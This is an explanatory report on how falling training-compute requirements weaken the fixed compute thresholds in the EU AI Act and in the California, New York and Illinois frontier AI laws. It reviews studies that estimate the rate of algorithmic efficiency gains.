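# Algorithmic efficiency and the declining reliability of training-compute thresholds in AI regulation

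## How compute thresholds work and why better algorithms weaken them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois have each chosen 10^26. Developers of models above these thresholds must assess risks, publish safety documents and report serious incidents, among other duties, most of which do not apply below the thresholds.

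Compute thresholds stay where legislators set them while training methods improve. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, architecture or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given level of performance. A developer can therefore train a model today with fewer operations than an equally capable model needed two years ago, and the new model may fall below a threshold that the old one exceeded. How serious this is for the law depends on how fast algorithms improve and on whether legislators meant to cover models of a certain ability or the most advanced models of the day.

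### What training compute counts

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, computers feed it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compare its predictions with the actual text and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. For each token, running the model forward takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. This gives the standard approximation:

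training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure Meta reported. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, engineers count only the active ones.

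The total can also be calculated from hardware records. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing the number of operations in a training run with the speed of the chips, which manufacturers quote in operations per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 would take about a thousand chips running for a year at full rated speed, and more in practice because real training runs fall well short of that speed.

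There is less agreement about which operations to count. Developers first "pretrain" a model on a huge body of text and then refine it, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts all activities meant to enhance the model before deployment, including generating synthetic training data. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Heim and Koessler propose counting only pretraining. They point out that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

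Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving later training out of the count can therefore miss large improvements that took relatively few operations. They also wrote in 2024, before developers began to put large budgets into reinforcement learning, so the argument that later training is too small to count is now somewhat weaker.

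### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for a model's danger, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Developers choose the size of the model and dataset before training starts, so they can use the approximation above to estimate compute in advance to within a tolerable error. A model's abilities can be tested only after it is trained, and its users can be counted only after it is released.

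Training compute is useful for estimating a model's ability because the two are related. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As compute increases, loss on data outside the training set falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical skills improve less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Early models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, training compute gives regulators a fair idea of a model's general strength but is a poor guide to which particular skills it has acquired.

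Compute also has administrative advantages. It is a single number, and a company that rents out computing capacity can confirm how much a customer used without learning the details of the model. Very large training runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without a list of exemptions. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold without changing methods will usually get a weaker model, which somewhat reduces the incentive to evade.

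That last advantage depends on the words "with the same methods". Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance, but they regard this as gradual technical progress, not as a way around the rules. That is a reasonable description of developers' motives, but a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold poses the same problem for a regulator whatever the motive.

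Both works treat the compute threshold as an initial filter, not as the sole basis for regulation. The filter should bring a model to the authorities' attention so that they can examine it in more detail and decide what precautions it needs. Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates, capability tests and measures of effective compute would all track danger more closely, but they prefer raw compute for the filter because the alternatives are much harder to measure. Both works defend thresholds on the condition that regulators update the number over time.

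### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Evaluators are to judge high impact capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks.

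Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Compute serves as evidence of these capabilities and does not define them, so a model below the threshold can still have them, and one above it can lack the risks that the Act is concerned with.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, so if the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them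 and the classification stands. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 direct providers to base such a challenge on the model's capabilities, according to a lawyers' commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

The Commission can designate models under 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include model and dataset size, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current.

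The EU's law can still cover models below its compute threshold, but the threshold affects who has to act first. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and bears the burden of showing that the model is harmless. A provider below the threshold must also notify if its model has high-impact capabilities, but no simple number alerts anyone to those capabilities, so in practice the Commission or its panel may have to find the model. As algorithms improve, more models with high-impact capabilities will fall below the threshold, and officials may have to look for them.

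The drafters foresaw some of this. Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, and to add to the benchmarks and indicators, when technological developments make this necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". Its two examples of such developments are "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". A delegated act is a regulation that the Commission adopts itself, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council, so changing the number does not take a new law. The article gives no formula, timetable or direction for changes, and lawyers and researchers disagree about how the Commission should use it.

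Neither the Commission nor the EU legislature has changed the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 so far. The largest revision of the Act to date is the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibited practices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the omnibus altered, and Article 51 is not among them.

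The consequences of crossing the compute threshold have grown. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and its infrastructure against attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, wherever the company has its headquarters.

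### Three American states and a revoked federal order

California was the first US state to write a compute threshold into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The statute defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model has broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses.

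SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a revenue test. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic transparency report when deploying it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and be subject only to the lighter requirements.

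Unlike the EU's rule, SB 53 gives developers of models above 10^26 operations no procedure for arguing that their models are harmless. For models below that threshold, its definition of a frontier model includes no alternative capability test, and the statute gives no one the Commission's power to designate a model. A model trained with a total of 9 × 10^25 operations therefore falls outside the definition, however capable it is.

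Legislators chose this rigidity during the bill's passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's last hearing, lists the changes they made to answer opponents. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and replaced it with an annual review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether and how to change the three definitions that set the law's scope (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer).

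In that review, the Department must weigh whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute appealed to legislators for much the same reasons, so these criteria favor keeping some kind of compute test even if the Department proposes a new number.

New York has since copied the Californian design. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined large developers by their compute spending, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead uses the 10^26 definition and the $500 million revenue test. From 2028, a new office in the state's Department of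 Financial Services must report each year and may recommend updates to the law. The codified version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, has the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, though it still attributes to New York a compute-cost test that the amended statute no longer has. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A year later, large frontier developers must publish their frameworks and start retaining independent auditors, a requirement that neither of the other states has. Under the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the state's emergency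 management agency reports yearly from 2029 and may recommend changes.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it when he took office.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
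| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Can a developer above the line rebut? | Yes, exceptionally | No | No | No |
| Route into the law for a model below the line | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | None in the definition | None in the definition | None in the definition |
| How the number can change | Delegated act of the Commission | New legislation, with yearly advice from 2027 | New legislation, with yearly reports from 2028 | New legislation, with yearly reports from 2029 |
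| Start | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The duties in the three state acts fit that approach because they leave developers to describe their own safety practices. But the trigger for those duties is a compute threshold fixed in statute, which the same technological change can make outdated.

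### How far a fixed number drifts

Effective compute measures how much the operations in a training run achieve. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a chosen base year. If one operation now achieves what took four in the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

From this definition follows a simple formula for the drift. Let T be the halving time, meaning the time in which algorithmic progress halves the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Let t be the time that has passed since the base date. Efficiency equals 1 at the start and doubles with every period of length T, so at time t it equals 2^(t/T). A run of C operations then has an effective compute of C × 2^(t/T). Now hold performance fixed. The effective compute it requires is fixed too, and equals C0, the number of operations that it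 took at the base date. Setting C × 2^(t/T) equal to C0 and solving for C gives:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/T)

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match the performance that 10^25 FLOP achieved in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. If that compute halves every 16 months, it falls by a factor of 2^1.75, about 3.4, in the 28 months to December 2026, to roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of about 11, to roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Both halving times are within the range that researchers have estimated from past models, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an intermediate figure of 9 months.

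If Meta's methods for training Llama 3.1 405B were typical of mid-2024, the 16-month halving time implies that a developer could match the model in December 2026 with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the EU's threshold, and the compute required would fall below it early in 2027. With the 8-month halving time, matching the model in December 2026 would take only about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and the compute required would have fallen below the threshold in late 2025.

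The largest training run that escapes the EU's presumption of systemic risk stays at 10^25 FLOP, but the model it can produce improves as algorithms do. In December 2026, such a run matches one that would have taken 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 at the slower rate of progress, or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the faster rate. At the faster rate, the EU now presumes systemic risk only at a level of performance that would have required more than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP when the Act came into force.

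Better algorithms weaken California's higher threshold too, because in the formula the compute needed for a given performance falls by the same proportion from any starting point. A tenfold fall takes 3.3 halving times. Performance that needed 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 will need only 10^25 FLOP by about March 2028 if the halving time is 8 months, or by the middle of 2030 if it is 16.

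These results depend on the formula's assumptions. It treats T as constant over time and the same for every skill. It also assumes that an improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one, and that the developer knows the best current methods, which leading companies often keep secret. A real model may fall above or below the curve. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to respond, but that expectation also relies on an assumption about T.

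### The two premises

The case against fixed thresholds rests on two premises. The first is that algorithmic efficiency rises quickly. If T were ten years, a threshold could last most of a decade before anyone had to revise it. The second is that a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on how it compares with other models of its time.

The premise about absolute capability is easy to overlook because training compute is also growing, which has the opposite effect on a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest runs would become some 25 times larger in 28 months. A fixed threshold would then cover more and more models, including many no longer close to the frontier, while still missing models with abilities that once took more compute than the threshold. It would be too low for someone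 who thinks that only the leading models are dangerous, but too high for someone who worries about a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon.

The laws contain both ideas. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk without reference to how good other models are, as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through such things as expert-level help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. In its findings, however, the legislature writes of tracking the frontier and sparing smaller companies behind it. It also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may then be needed.

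The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) ties systemic risk to the most advanced models at any given time, because these may bring risks not seen before. But it also says that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

There is a sound argument for the relative view. When a capability first appears, only a few companies have it, which gives them and the authorities time to study it and build defences before it spreads. If those defences work, the same capability is less dangerous when cheaper models acquire it. Heim and Koessler accordingly argue that a threshold should depend partly on how well society can cope with attacks and failures, and they would raise it if the models it covers turned out to pose limited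 risk. Without such defences, however, instructions for a weapon remain just as useful to an attacker after a better model comes out, and they may now come from a developer that needs only a tenth of the compute and that no regulator has ever had reason to contact.

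## Estimates from the historical record of trained models

Most estimates of the halving time come from models that developers trained for their own purposes. Researchers record each model's release date, training compute and performance, then look for later models that match earlier ones with less compute. The decline over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability is called catch-up progress.

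*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organization Epoch AI, illustrates efficiency gains with a curve that plots capability against training compute for one set of methods. An innovation, such as better filtering of training data, moves the curve to the left because each level of capability now takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the result of the new one. But researchers rarely have a whole curve for any one year. They have scattered models of different sizes and dates, and their estimates differ largely because they fill the gaps in different ways.

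### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much less compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They trained open-source versions of well-known later designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly with the suggested settings. They then counted the operations each design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which was 79.1% when any of its top five guesses could be correct.

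By 2019, the compute required to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen by a factor of 44. The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute required halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The method is easy to follow, but the result depends on details of old training runs. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the learning rate in newer designs, a small change that often made those designs look two to four times more efficient.

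Progress on other tasks was often faster. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer, a new design for machine translation, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. They found halving times of four months for the game of Go and 25 days for the game Dota 2, but those came from single research groups improving their own systems over a year or less.

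They thought their method understated overall algorithmic progress. It starts counting only once some model has reached a capability, so it leaves out the advances that made the capability possible. This omission matters less for compute thresholds, where the concern is how soon a known capability can be achieved with less compute than the legal threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of new training runs. They collected results for 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet and estimated each one's training compute from its design, the size of its dataset and the number of passes through the data. They fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, data and year of publication. The year stands in for better methods, since a later model with the same compute and data should be more accurate only if methods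 have improved.

The halving time comes from comparing two coefficients in the fitted equation. Each unit of the natural logarithm of compute adds 0.154 to a term that raises accuracy, and each year adds 0.159 to the same term. Doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. Better methods add the same amount in roughly 0.67 years, or eight months. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data. Across these refits, the mean halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

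Part of the gap between 9 months and 16 comes from the choice of AlexNet as the target. Early designs can make up for poor methods with a moderate amount of extra compute when the target is easy, but they might need an enormous amount when it is hard, so the calculated saving becomes enormous too. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the halving time is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% on the first guess, but only 0.7 months for 88%. So even for a single task, the halving time depends on the level of ability a legislator has in mind.

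### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most widely cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 400 models from over 200 papers and their own tests, and about 231 had all the information they needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The main analysis includes at most three models from each paper so that a few papers with many models don't dominate the results.

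Their measure of performance is how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Papers usually report this as perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the loss, L. The analysis starts from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated empirically. A larger model reduces the second term, and more data reduces the third.

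Ho and colleagues then let the effective size of the model and of the dataset grow with time. If t is the number of years since a reference date, a model with N parameters counts as if it had N × e^(nt), and D tokens count as D × e^(dt). The rates n and d describe how fast better methods stretch parameters and data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add up, and effective compute grows as e^((n+d)t). It doubles when (n+d)t equals ln 2, so the halving time is:

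T = ln 2 / (n + d)

Their central coefficients give n ≈ 0.06 and d ≈ 0.90 a year, so T ≈ 0.72 years, or just under nine months. Across random resamples of the data, the median T was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This median corresponds to a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3.

The values of n and d are much less certain than their sum. Neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. In resamples where n is higher, d tends to be lower, so the halving time stays fairly stable. The data therefore support a conclusion about compute as a whole, but not about whether developers got better at using parameters or at using data.

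The choice of equation adds further uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions, for example with different rates for each text collection or with exponents that change over time. They tested each version by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing result. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median halving time was 7.8 months, but the 95% range ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. That range is equivalent to an annual efficiency gain of between 1.6 and 256 times.

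The central estimate therefore changes little when the equation changes, but the upper limit on the rate of improvement changes substantially. Policy documents tend to quote narrower ranges. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, which matches the interval for the preferred equation alone.

Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, as Hernandez and Brown had done. They looked for later models that predicted text about as well as each of three earlier ones, and fitted a line to the compute used to train them. The halving time was 5.9 months at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2, 6.9 months at that of DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 months at that of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These figures fall on both sides of the central estimate, but they again vary with the target model.

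The transformer, which became the standard design for language models after 2017, accounts for a large part of the efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, which equals nearly two years of average progress. Progress can thus come in jumps, and a regulator who assumes a constant halving time could underestimate the next one.

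The study covers only pretraining. It leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step. These can make a trained model much more useful, so the estimate is probably too low for the models that regulators now deal with. The study also does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, because both reduce the amount of data needed. This does not matter for a compute threshold, since both weaken it equally.

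### Why compute and calendar time are hard to separate

Training runs grew roughly a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, according to Ho and colleagues, while methods also improved. A typical 2022 model therefore differs from a typical 2016 model in both methods and size, and an analyst has to decide how much of the improvement to credit to each.

A simplified version of the problem shows why small errors matter. Let performance rise by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Suppose that performance improves by s a year in total, while the logarithm of compute grows by g a year. Extra compute then explains k × g of the yearly improvement, and better methods explain the rest, s − k × g. Dividing by k converts that remainder into compute:

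rate of algorithmic progress = s/k − g

Suppose that s is 1 and g is 1.4, so compute grows about fourfold a year. If k is 0.4, the rate is 1.1, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year. If k is 0.3, the factor is almost 7. Underestimating k, the value of extra compute, by a quarter therefore more than doubles the estimated yearly factor of algorithmic progress.

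If every developer had followed the same growth path, k could not be estimated from the data. The estimate depends on models that depart from the trend, such as small models trained late or large ones trained early. The sample in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* contains many of both, but Ho and colleagues still name the overlap between scale and date as a source of uncertainty. A more fundamental problem is that some methods help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues from experiments that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains.

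### A common scale for benchmark scores

How well a model predicts Wikipedia text is an indirect measure of the abilities that worry legislators. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure those abilities more directly, but the best models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within a year or two. Early models score close to zero on the hard new ones, so no single benchmark covers a long period.

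*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, puts many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score rises along an S-shaped curve as that difference grows, and is 50% when the two are equal. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the study can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The main fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 2.65.

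To estimate algorithmic progress from capability, the researchers needed to know k, the capability gained from extra compute. They estimated it within three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Models in a family share the same methods and data and differ only in the amount of compute, so the effect of compute can be separated from the effect of time. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, better methods added about 0.297 units of capability a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold a year.

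But the three families contain only twelve models, and their values of k differ. The annual factor is 4 with the value from Llama 2 and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues give an overall range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the others.

They also estimated k from all models with known compute, which gave 2.7- to 3.5-fold a year. They consider this too low because later models in such a sample also have better methods. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. Direct comparison of models with similar capability gave 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. Only the lowest of these figures is close to the earlier estimate from text prediction, and most are well above it.

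The same study estimates that better methods alone raise capability by around 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, when training compute is held constant. This rate applies directly to a developer who stays just below a fixed threshold. On the study's scale, 0.3 units is about the improvement from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, to GPT-4.5, released in early 2025.

A related estimate uses time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the formula s/k − g to these data, with s as the growth of the time horizon, and gives an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. This estimate includes improvements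 made after pretraining, but its central value is not far above the one for pretraining alone.

### The case for 60-fold a year

In late 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, it identifies every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models is the rate of catch-up progress at that score.

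The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. A weighted average of the slopes implies that required compute falls nearly 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The median slope implies a 16-fold annual fall, or a halving about every three months. MIRI's overall judgment, which also draws on earlier studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The average depends heavily on one score level. At an index score of 45, the fitted fall in required compute is about 30,000-fold a year, and without that level the weighted average drops to about 25-fold. The first model in the data to reach 45 was Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The difference arose because xAI had used more compute than the result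 required, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the fitted fall at this level is more than a thousandfold a year, which suggests that a handful of models is too few for a reliable slope.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had run into the same problem, so they put their direct comparisons in an appendix. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

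Errors in the compute figures also raise the measured rate of progress. The analysis selects the model with the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute is greatly underestimated gets selected, while one whose compute is overestimated is usually left out. Early versions gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because of a few wrong entries. Some of the most efficient models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also missing, because these companies publish little about their training compute. Including them could make the measured progress faster or slower, depending on where they fall on the line.

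Critics also object that benchmark scores from 2023 and 2025 are not comparable. Developers may tune newer models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time (contamination). Either would let a small recent model match the score of an older, larger one without matching its ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of this effect. They compared models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers had publicized with scores on benchmarks they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicized benchmarks, a difference that chance could easily explain. At their average k, though, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of compute. That would matter little over several years, but it could noticeably inflate a slope fitted to models released a few months apart.

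Another objection is that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do better on benchmarks partly because they use more compute for each answer. The training total does not include this compute. In MIRI's own cross-check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, from about seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it in reasoning mode. But it wrote so much more text for each answer that it cost more to use.

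Leaving out the compute used to run a model is a serious flaw when comparing total costs. It matters much less for compute thresholds, because the law counts training compute, and a model that must think longer to reach a dangerous ability still has that ability. MIRI adds that running a model is usually cheap compared with what a malicious user could afford. Tuning models to the tests and contamination of training data with test questions undermine the estimate more, because higher test scores alone don't make a model more dangerous.

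Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones, out of their main analysis because the compute of the final training run does not capture everything that went into them. MIRI included them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice makes more sense for measuring catch-up progress. However, the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the legal figure for a distilled model may be higher than the one in Epoch AI's database.

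*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps explain how fast catch-up can coexist with slower general progress. Over the period it covers, most of the improvement at the frontier came from more compute, and advances shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times more efficient. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability nevertheless fell by as much as 8,000-fold. That larger figure also includes methods private to one developer, which can change the compute required by a factor of up to 61, and innovations in single models. A threshold meant to catch models of a fixed ability therefore becomes outdated faster than estimates of general progress suggest.

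Still, 60-fold a year is too fast a rate to extrapolate for long with the drift formula. Performance that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would need only about 7 × 10^20 by December 2026, which a single A100 chip running at its rated speed could complete in less than a month. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already cautioned against such extrapolation at a much slower rate. Their central estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. MIRI's analysis best supports the conclusion that the training compute needed to match a given benchmark score fell by well over threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. One critic of the method agreed with that conclusion and, for one capability level, predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

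### Model size and inference price

Some frequently quoted trends describe quantities other than training compute. The "densing law", for example, holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance falls exponentially over time. Smaller models are cheaper to run and fit on smaller devices, but they do not necessarily take less compute to train. If a developer replaces a model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with an equally capable one of 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion, both take about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train (6 × parameters × tokens), so the new model has the same position relative to a compute threshold as the old one.

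Inference prices, which are what users pay to run a model, have a similar weakness because their decline also reflects cheaper chips, companies' pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews the main studies, including one by Cottier and colleagues, which found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level.

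*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to isolate how much algorithms contribute to the falling price of running AI models. It uses open-weight models, which many companies can host, to limit the effect of any one seller's profit margin, and then removes hardware improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. At a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the remaining improvement is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

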